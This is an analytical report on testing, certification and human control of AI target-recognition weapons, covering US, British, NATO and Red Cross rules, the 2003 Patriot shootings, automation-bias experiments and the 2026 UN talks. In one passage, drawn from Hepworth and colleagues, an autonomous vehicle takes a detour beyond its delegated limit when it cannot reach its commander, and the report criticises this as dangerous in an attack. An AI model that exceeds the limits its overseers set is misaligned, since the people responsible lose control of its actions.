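Engineers usually draw a development process as a V. They work down one side from requirements to detailed design, and up the other from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first, engineers do the following:

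1. They define what the model must do and the conditions in which it must work, which they call its operational design domain.
2. They turn those conditions into requirements for the data, such as equal shares of day and night images.
3. They collect or simulate the images and assign each one to a single dataset, so that no test image is also a training image.
4. They train the model, then test it on unseen images, on deliberately difficult ones, and for how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

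In the second V, they install the trained model on the aircraft's computer and test it again there.

At the 2025 German aerospace congress, Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart applied the first V to a hypothetical target-recognition system. Their paper, *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, describes a surveillance drone with an infrared sensor and a classifier that marks vehicles, weapons and military sites for an operator, who makes the decisions.

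The example shows that data requirements affect which errors a test can reveal. Decoys must appear in 10 percent of the images in most datasets and in 40 percent of those used to test robustness, so the classifier must be tested on decoys before it can pass. But 84 percent of the images in most datasets must contain a target, and no requirement covers civilian vehicles. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a target.

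The example also contains an inconsistency that learning assurance should catch. Under the general requirements, the drone must work in desert, mountains, towns, coasts and forests. The more detailed list, which determines the images, covers snow, forest, sea, mountains and towns. A classifier could therefore meet every data requirement without a single desert image. A careful reviewer would notice this gap during the step of the process that checks the detailed requirements against the general ones.

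The target classifier's safety rating is hard to accept. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. De Cacqueray and colleagues rated the classifier level E, based on its function and planned use. They gave the stricter level D to their other example, a camera system that locates aircraft during mid-air refuelling. They still recommend the full process for the target classifier because a mission may depend on it.

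Level E makes sense if safety means avoiding aircraft accidents and the operator examines every target properly. It is much less convincing if the operator has 11 seconds to look at a marked vehicle and usually accepts the software's answer. The reasoning would fail completely for the Army's munition, which has no operator to catch a mistake. A military version of the method would have to include the people an attack might kill by mistake in its safety assessment.

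### British and NATO rules, and the missing error limit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules don't cover military aircraft, so each European country certifies its own. NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and governability. These principles give a test programme its aims but don't specify how to test, and de Cacqueray and colleagues expect that armed forces may need new standards for AI.

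Britain's Ministry of Defence issued more detailed guidance in 2024 in JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) consider the guidance a stronger foundation than Directive 3000.09. JSP 936 proposes certification, third-party audits and a ban on handing certain decisions to machines. An outside audit would be valuable for a weapon like the Army's munition because someone other than the buyer and the manufacturer would examine the results. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the guidance isn't binding regulation and leaves open how to validate models that change.

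Directive 3000.09, Article 36 and NATO's principles set no numerical error limit. The Airbus example requires a minimum average precision but leaves the figure as a placeholder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite no figure from the British guidance and criticise military frameworks in general for lacking concrete metrics.

Each programme needs its own limit on false alarms, because the harm from a given false-alarm rate depends on local traffic. The directive takes a step towards such limits by making the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

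For the munition, the Army could require tests to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the classifier raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles in daylight over desert and farmland. The Army should set this figure before testing begins, because officials who decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, with money spent and troops waiting, will be tempted to accept whatever the classifier achieved.

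### When a retrained model needs new tests

Suppose that, three weeks after the munition enters service, the enemy covers its launchers with a new kind of net and the classifier starts to miss them. Engineers collect images of the nets and retrain the model. Retraining leaves the code unchanged but alters many of the numbers that determine the model's answers.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive doesn't define a "substantial" model update or specify how often the military should re-evaluate retrained models. They add that critics, including some in the defence industry, fear weapons may enter service without rigorous review.

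The criticism is right about senior review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of their approval. The directive doesn't specify whether retraining counts as changing an algorithm, or whether a new camouflage net counts as a substantially different countermeasure.

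The rule on testing is stricter. After the initial operational tests, any further change to the system must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The Army would therefore have to test the retrained model even if nobody considered the update substantial, though it would have a lot of freedom to decide which tests were appropriate. Applied to four changes, the directive appears to require the following:

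| Change | New tests | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the munition to recognise launchers under new nets | Yes | Unclear |
| Adding fuel lorries as a target class | Yes | Probably, unless the first approval covered them |
| Moving the unchanged munition from desert to towns | Probably, because the surroundings have changed | Probably, if the approval covered only deserts |
| Letting a semi-autonomous drone attack without an operator's approval | Yes | Yes, unless another exemption applies |

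The third case is easy to overlook because the software has not changed since it passed. The directive requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.

Repeating the full approval process for every update would be a mistake. Engineers in Ukraine often retrain their models because of new decoys, and de Cacqueray and colleagues warn that military updates may come too often for a certification process designed for civil aircraft. Keeping the old model in use while the Army waits for approval is also unsafe, because the munition may miss real launchers or attack the wrong vehicles. Speed also matters under the directive, which requires tests of how quickly engineers can reprogram a weapon with new data.

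Engineers would need to repeat the old tests as well as check the retrained classifier against the new nets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including settings in its original training data. The retrained classifier might find every launcher under a net but start to mistake covered hay wagons for launchers.

Most of that work can be fast. A computer that processes 30 images a second can run 30,000 stored images in about 17 minutes. The Army would need new images for the nets, but about 60 independent trials without a miss would show a miss rate below one in 20. An army could do both within weeks.

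Stored test images become less useful each time developers submit a model to be tested on them. If 20 retrained versions all have unacceptable error rates, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the images from developers, recording every failed attempt and regularly adding new images.

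The best solution is to set the limits of an update in advance. When senior officials first approve the munition, they could allow the Army to retrain it for the same targets and kind of terrain, provided that each version passes a fixed set of tests. A new target class or a move into towns would need their approval. The directive's wording already permits this, because it compares a change with the scope of the earlier approval. This would answer much of the criticism from Simmons-Edler and colleagues without making soldiers wait months for protection against a new net.

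### Who does the testing

All of this depends on testers who can reject a weapon their own side wants. At the Pentagon, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for operational tests and judges whether the weapons the office oversees meet them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress decides the actual budget and could reject the cut.

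The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would also require the same office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help testers find weaknesses that recur across weapons. A much smaller office would probably have to examine fewer programmes or rely more on results from the services that want the weapons.

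Another part of the draft would put a military commander in charge of much of this testing. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, describes a new robotics command whose head would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment, up to $20 million per contract. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) says the draft would permit the command, but the Arms Control Association reports that it would require one.

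The case for this arrangement is that people who use drones every day know how they fail, and a single command could test every service's drones against the same decoys. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) warned more broadly that the command would greatly complicate developing uncrewed aircraft.

A more serious problem for testing is the conflict of interest when a commander who has promised to field thousands of drones by a certain date also decides whether their classifiers are good enough. The American services already have their own test organisations, but the Pentagon's test office oversees them. The proposed cut would weaken that office just as the new commander gained influence.

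On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented plans for a similar US command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to propose a commander to the president by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin work by October 1. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems, and the mission statement does not mention testing.

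Hegseth's new autonomous command doesn't yet have a secure legal or financial basis. Creating it requires a law, although Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act, according to the memo that Vincent obtained. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass.

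The Senate committee's draft is not law either. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text negotiated with the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the test office, regional test hubs and an alternative test route for selected programmes. A robotics commander would become the chief tester by statute only if the final act contains that provision. Congress could limit the conflict of interest by letting the commander run the tests but requiring the command to give the Pentagon's test office all raw results, including those of every model version that failed.

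## What human control over an attack consists of

A weapon can pass every test and review without anyone having settled who controls it during an attack. Control over an attack is made up of decisions, and a weapon can leave some of them to people and others to software. The US Army's imagined munition, which searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for air-defence vehicles, involves five:

- **The kind of target.** Staff officers allow attacks on air-defence vehicles but not on fuel lorries, and they set the confidence threshold.
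- **The area.** They choose the square and mark any villages inside it that the munition must avoid.
- **The duration.** They let the munition search for 30 minutes, after which it must turn back or crash somewhere harmless.
- **The particular target.** Someone or something picks one launcher out of all the vehicles in the square.
- **The order to stop.** Someone calls off the attack because the crew have surrendered or a bus has pulled up alongside.

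People set the kind of target, the area and the duration before launch, and tight limits leave less to decide later. If the square shrinks to a single hilltop with one launcher on it, choosing the area is nearly the same as choosing the target. Armies have also long used weapons that nobody can stop once they are fired, such as artillery, where a gun crew can make the other four decisions but can't recall a shell.

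### When a decision is more than a formality

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, describe a premise common to accounts of human control: someone who presses a button because a computer indicated it, without understanding the situation, doesn't have an acceptable level of control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find similar conditions in most definitions. These definitions call for trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene and time to use it, a weapon that testers have found predictable, and a system of accountability.

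Human control requires four things of the person making the decision. One is knowing how the system fails. An operator who knows that the classifier confuses mobile cranes with missile launchers can look for a hook and cable. An overall accuracy figure, such as 95 percent, doesn't help the operator decide where to look. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system on and off for more than 35 years, concludes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

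The operator also needs enough information to check the software's answer. A label and a score don't provide that, because they come from the same model that may be wrong. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the defence manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a possible aid for submarine crews. In its example, the classifier's output doesn't settle whether a vessel is military or civilian, and a coloured overlay shows that the signs of a military vessel come largely from a harpoon. A person can then see that the vessel is a fishing boat. The example is imagined, not a test with real crews. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also make people trust a system more than they should.

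Time is often the scarcest of the four. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres to its target in 11 seconds, and a three-second video lag leaves its operator only eight.

Finally, the operator needs a way to intervene that works. An order to stop has to reach the weapon, and the control has to do what the operator thinks it does. Neither is certain in combat, even when the operator has plenty of time and understands the situation.

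### Approving each target

A person who approves every target is in control of the attack if the weapon can't fire without that approval, and if the person can tell the software's right suggestions from its wrong ones and actually checks each suggestion before approving it.

In an example from Wood and Rebera, a classifier marks an unarmed man as a threat for reasons nobody could have foreseen. A guard looks at the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and rejects the classification. On a weapon that selects its own targets, the same mistake could have killed him. Human approval can therefore catch errors that testers did not anticipate and that limits set in advance may miss.

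The example assumes that the guard looks carefully. People often don't, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion more than its reliability justifies. This bias can make people act on a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

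The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The American investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the battery's crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

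Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley explains that they apparently wanted a second look before each shot. Soon afterwards, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18.

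The safeguard let a person prevent any launch. But the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what "ready" would do in automatic mode, and so approved an attack without meaning to. An Army board later concluded there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

Automation bias was only part of the cause. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors contributed to the Tornado's loss, including a failure of the equipment that identifies the aircraft as friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this identification system performed very poorly throughout the war and that batteries received too little information from other units. It also found that the Army had trained operators to trust Patriot's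 largely automatic software, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. In this war, however, there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 allied flights.

So many friendly aircraft were flying that even rare mistakes made up a large share of Patriot's engagements. Its two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18 percent of its 11 engagements. The shootings show how a crew can accept a false classification, and how an extra approval step can fail when people misunderstand it. Patriot didn't use a modern trained classifier, so these cases can't establish how often one would fail.

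Training had made the crews' task harder. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War. In a 1992 working paper, he had warned about relying on the automatic mode.

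The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. A general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that nobody should expect people to stay alert when their main job is to watch a machine that is nearly always right.

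More human control also slowed Patriot's response. After the second shooting, the Air Force let Patriot batteries fire only with its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the rule made Patriot largely unusable. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm. Hawley accepts that automatic fire is necessary against a mass missile attack, where a crew that checked each shot could be overwhelmed.

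### Experiments on accepting advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

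Participants gave a first answer in each round. They usually then received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it, but in some rounds they got no advice and had to keep their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and said it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. They varied at random whether the advice was right.

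People changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI program, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after more than 25 percent of the AI recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right.

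These figures measure how often advice changed people's minds, not how often it misled them. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one described as well tested. Advice from a well-trained human analyst also changed people's answers, slightly more often than advice from a well-tested AI program did.

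Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes more directly. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could find the right answer in the picture.

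After adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, wrong AI advice led civilians to abandon a right answer an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. These rates include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI program and so had no right answer to abandon. If first answers were right as often as during practice (52 percent of the time for civilians and 77 percent for cadets), wrong advice overturned about 35 percent of the civilians' right answers and 11 percent of the cadets'.

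The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it, because the cadets were also better at the task and answered three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Experience doesn't always keep people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss something the automation had failed to report.

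The experiment provides less evidence about the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report this "algorithm aversion" in about 45 percent of trials for both groups. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so that figure would mean participants rejected nearly all the good advice. It appears to include trials in which people kept their answer because the AI program agreed with them. The error can be deadly. Before the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it, according to Kahn and colleagues.

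Real operators may do worse than the cadets. A review that Kahn and colleagues cited found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a classifier identify 200 vehicles correctly has less reason to examine the next one, so improving the software may weaken the human check on it.

A flawed check can still be valuable. On the road with 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles, only 49 percent of the classifier's alarms were right. If an operator accepted every correct alarm and rejected 80 percent of the wrong ones, the share of attacks on real targets would rise to 83 percent. It would stay at 49 percent if the operator accepted everything. To find out which case is closer to how operators behave, an army would have to test them together with the software, under realistic time pressure, with wrong suggestions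 mixed in among the right ones.

A person who approves each target is in control only if they can, and regularly do, reject the wrong ones. Being careful doesn't help when the image lacks the necessary detail. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the three features was completely hidden, and participants sometimes had no way to work out the answer. Similarly, an operator may have no way to recognize an ambulance in an infrared image that doesn't show its red cross.

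### Control set before launch

The opposite view is that people can exercise all the control they need before launch. A commander who chooses the kind of target, the area and the duration has decided what the weapon may do, much as a gun crew does before firing. This is enough only if nothing relevant changes before the strike and the software attacks only what the commander intended.

Suppose a loitering munition has locked on to a tank that its operator chose, and jamming then cuts the link for two minutes. A second munition searches an area for two hours with no link at all. People control different parts of the two attacks:

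| Decision | Link lost for two minutes | Two-hour search without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Operator | Commander, before launch |
| Area | Operator | Commander, before launch |
| Duration | Operator | Commander, before launch |
| Particular target | Operator, before the link failed | Software |
| Order to stop | Nobody, until the link returns | Nobody |

In the two-minute case, people lose only the ability to stop the attack. A shell fired at a distant target can be in the air for more than a minute, and armies accept that nobody can stop it. The tank's crew could surrender or a bus could drive up during those two minutes, but an operator who had just checked the scene would have good reason to think both unlikely.

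The operator can also decide in advance whether the munition should attack, circle until the link returns, or fly away if the link fails. Circling lets the operator stop the attack once the link returns, but the tank may escape in the meantime. An operator might reasonably let the attack continue in open desert, but circling would be better beside a busy road. Deciding in advance can therefore give the operator enough control during a short interruption, provided that the software stays locked on to the same tank.

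An attack is much more likely to become unlawful over two hours than over two minutes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any two minutes that something happens to make it unlawful, such as a refugee convoy entering the area. The chance that this happens at least once in two hours is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 percent. The 1 percent is illustrative, but any small risk accumulates in the same way. A car travelling at 40 km/h can cross the ten-kilometre square in 15 minutes, so nearly all the traffic the munition encounters may have arrived after the commander last looked.

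The software also chooses the particular target, so its mistakes matter much more than in the two-minute case, because nobody has looked at the vehicle it attacks and a false alarm leads directly to a strike.

Giving the second munition a permanent link would be of limited help, because someone would have to watch two hours of video in which almost nothing happened, and Hawley says people do that kind of work badly. It would make more sense for the munition to search alone and alert an operator when it finds a possible launcher. The operator would then have one picture to examine instead of two hours of video, but would still need enough time and detail to decide whether to approve the attack.

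If jamming makes that impossible, the commander can shorten the permission. With the same 1 percent risk, a ten-minute search has about a 5 percent chance of encountering such a change. A scout aircraft could also check the area just before each search. Control set before launch can remain adequate for longer in places where little is likely to change, so two hours might be acceptable for a search over open sea, far from shipping lanes.

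### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace the idea of control with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, slows decisions and depends on a radio link that an enemy will attack. Armies already have an alternative called mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to work out how.

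Under their proposal, a machine would have similar freedom "within certified and bounded behaviour and performance envelopes", meaning the limits within which testers have shown that it works. The commander would remain responsible for the mission. Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, in which people would write advance instructions for a weapon, as patients do for their doctors.

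Hepworth and colleagues use a non-weapon example, an uncrewed ground vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes that trade speed against concealment. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time.

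Dust on the track reveals the vehicle's position, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3 percent, and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the link returns.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for a wounded soldier it probably is, because he could die waiting. In an attack, the same behaviour would be dangerous. The vehicle exceeded its delegated limit when nobody could object, to serve the commander's wider purpose. A munition that did the same might follow a launcher out of the munition's permitted square and into a village. The Pentagon's directive is safer because it requires such a weapon to break off the attack or seek an operator's input.

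The proposal has advantages over both simpler views. It doesn't rely on a person at a screen to catch every mistake, and it requires the commander to decide in advance when the machine must report back. It also covers lost communication links, whereas a rule requiring human approval for each target would have to forbid the attack when the link is lost.

But limits based on tests are reliable only if the tests are thorough. If testers never showed the classifier a hay wagon under a net, its certified limits may include farmland where it will attack hay wagons. Wood and Rebera worry that when a system is opaque, a commander can't exclude a danger nobody has discovered.

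The machine must also detect when it is operating outside the conditions in which it was reliable. A human subordinate who reaches the valley and finds a market instead of an enemy camp will usually realise that the order no longer makes sense. The classifier in the US Air Force test reported high confidence even when it was usually wrong. If a munition used that classifier, nothing would trigger a report back, because the classifier's confidence would still be high.

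Every form of control depends on testing, as a defender of the proposal could point out. An operator who approves targets also needs to know how the classifier fails, and learns this mostly from tests. But an attentive operator can still notice an error that no test revealed, as the guard did with the unarmed man, and nobody can do this once the machine is on its own.

Limits on time, area and number of strikes depend much less on the classifier than limits on targets. A timer can end a search after ten minutes even if the software cannot tell a launcher from a hay wagon. A map boundary also works as long as the munition's navigation is accurate, and a munition with one warhead can make only one mistaken strike. An instruction to attack only air-defence vehicles, or to hold fire near civilians, works only if the software recognises them. A commander who doubts the classifier's tests should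 therefore rely more on a small area and a short search than on a carefully worded list of targets.

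## How much human control states require

Governments have not agreed on how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long, when it picks its own target. The United States, Britain, NATO and the Red Cross each use a different formula for human control, and none includes a number. The US Army has imagined a munition that searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre square for air-defence vehicles for 30 minutes and attacks without human approval. It is a useful test of these formulas, with the added assumption that it has no radio link after launch.

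### The official formulas

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but doesn't define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence bill, cites a reading by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. On her reading, a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't have to control it by hand. The weapon can then operate by itself. A munition meets this standard if senior officials have approved it and an informed commander launches it.

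The vague wording has some merit, because no single rule on human approval would suit every weapon. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a crew hunting launchers may have half an hour. But the officials who want a weapon also decide how much human judgement is appropriate for it, and an outsider has no fixed standard for arguing that they required too little.

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar test in its 2022 policy on military AI. The ministry considers weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set before launch. The policy could therefore allow the munition if the ministry judges that the square is small enough and the half hour short enough for the place where the army will use it.

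NATO's principles cover all military uses of AI, not just weapons. Members agreed in 2021 that a person must clearly be responsible for each use, and that people must be able to take steps such as switching a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can switch off the munition without a communications link. A timer will end its search after 30 minutes, but won't stop it from mistakenly diving at a hay wagon after ten minutes. On a strict reading, the principle on unintended behavior is harder to meet than the American formula, though NATO hasn't specified whether an automatic cut-off is enough.

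The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants meaningful human control, which means people must be able to understand, direct and limit a weapon's effects. It used the phrase again in its November 18 statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. It would regulate the rest by combining limits on target types, area, duration and scale with rules that allow use only where no civilians are present and require supervision that leaves time to intervene.

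Applied to the munition and to a version that hunts soldiers, the formulas appear to give these results, assuming that the attack is otherwise lawful:

| Formula | Air-defence vehicles in empty desert | Air-defence vehicles in busy farmland | Soldiers on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Allowed after senior approval | Allowed if the approval covers farmland | Allowed after senior approval |
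| British "context-appropriate human involvement" | Probably allowed | Depends on how tight the limits are | No separate ban |
| NATO principles | Allowed if an automatic cut-off is enough | Allowed on the same condition, which is harder to justify | No separate ban |
| Red Cross "meaningful human control" | Doubtful without a link | Not allowed | Banned |

Whether a formula rules anything out in advance matters more than whether it uses the word "judgment" or "control". Only the Red Cross formula excludes whole classes of target, for reasons given in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

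The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and that can change before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A munition programmed to attack fuel lorries has the same problem, because a camera can't show whom a lorry supplies. The restriction would rule out some attacks that the law of war permits, but the military disadvantage is reduced because an army could still attack the bus or the lorry with a weapon whose operator had chosen that particular vehicle.

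The proposed ban on targeting people is more contested. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A defender of such weapons could argue that artillery may lawfully shell a trench that holds only enemy soldiers, even though soldiers can't surrender to a shell. The comparison is fair for civilians, since none are in the trench, but weaker for surrender. A gun crew fires at a position, whereas a drone that recognises people may target an individual soldier after he has raised his hands.

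The ICRC also warns that police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. A rule that covered only battlefield use would do little about either danger.

### What the UN draft would limit

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in 2016 they decided to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines Britain's term "context-appropriate" with "judgement", which the United States prefers, and "control", which the Red Cross prefers.

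Under that draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They should do so partly by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of attacks it can carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning in flight. People should be able to deactivate it in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

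The Army's munition could meet all these conditions. It has one class of target, a fixed square, a 30-minute limit, one warhead, a model that stops learning before launch and a timer that ends the flight. Because of the "and/or", it wouldn't need a radio link.

But a version that searched for 12 hours would also have a time limit. In the farmland example, with one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles and 40 such vehicles every half hour, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle if it finds no launcher is about 4 percent in 30 minutes and 62 percent in 12 hours. The draft doesn't set a maximum duration or an acceptable risk, so a government would have to judge whether people could "adequately" anticipate the effects. Its answer would depend on how well testers had measured false alarms.

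The December draft also had a clause restricting these weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which the ICRC interprets as objects that are military by nature. By July 2026 the chair's draft no longer contained the restriction, and it had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked the group to add both, but still considered the draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

The group made further changes before it adopted its report on September 4. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records governments' reactions a week later. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the absence of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and France the absence of limits on systems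 that alter their own mission. The December draft shows what negotiators discussed, but some of it is not in the adopted report.

Other governments were more satisfied. The American delegate praised "tremendous progress" in explaining the human element. Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which seems to allow control through limits set before launch. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as falling short of the progress made in the talks but sufficient as a basis for negotiations.

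*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Turkey's statement on the day states adopted the report makes that a reasonable question. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, whereas Austria accepted the same report as the basis for negotiating one.

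### The decision of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. Under their plan, an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is an addition to the convention, and it binds the states that join the protocol.

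The convention's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news service Jurist reported that, under the final document, the expert group will draft an international instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision that most parties want.

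The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Its delegate argued in September that states still needed to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when they should review modified ones. She or he asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The two-year drafting mandate gives the United States much of the time it wanted without committing it to a treaty.

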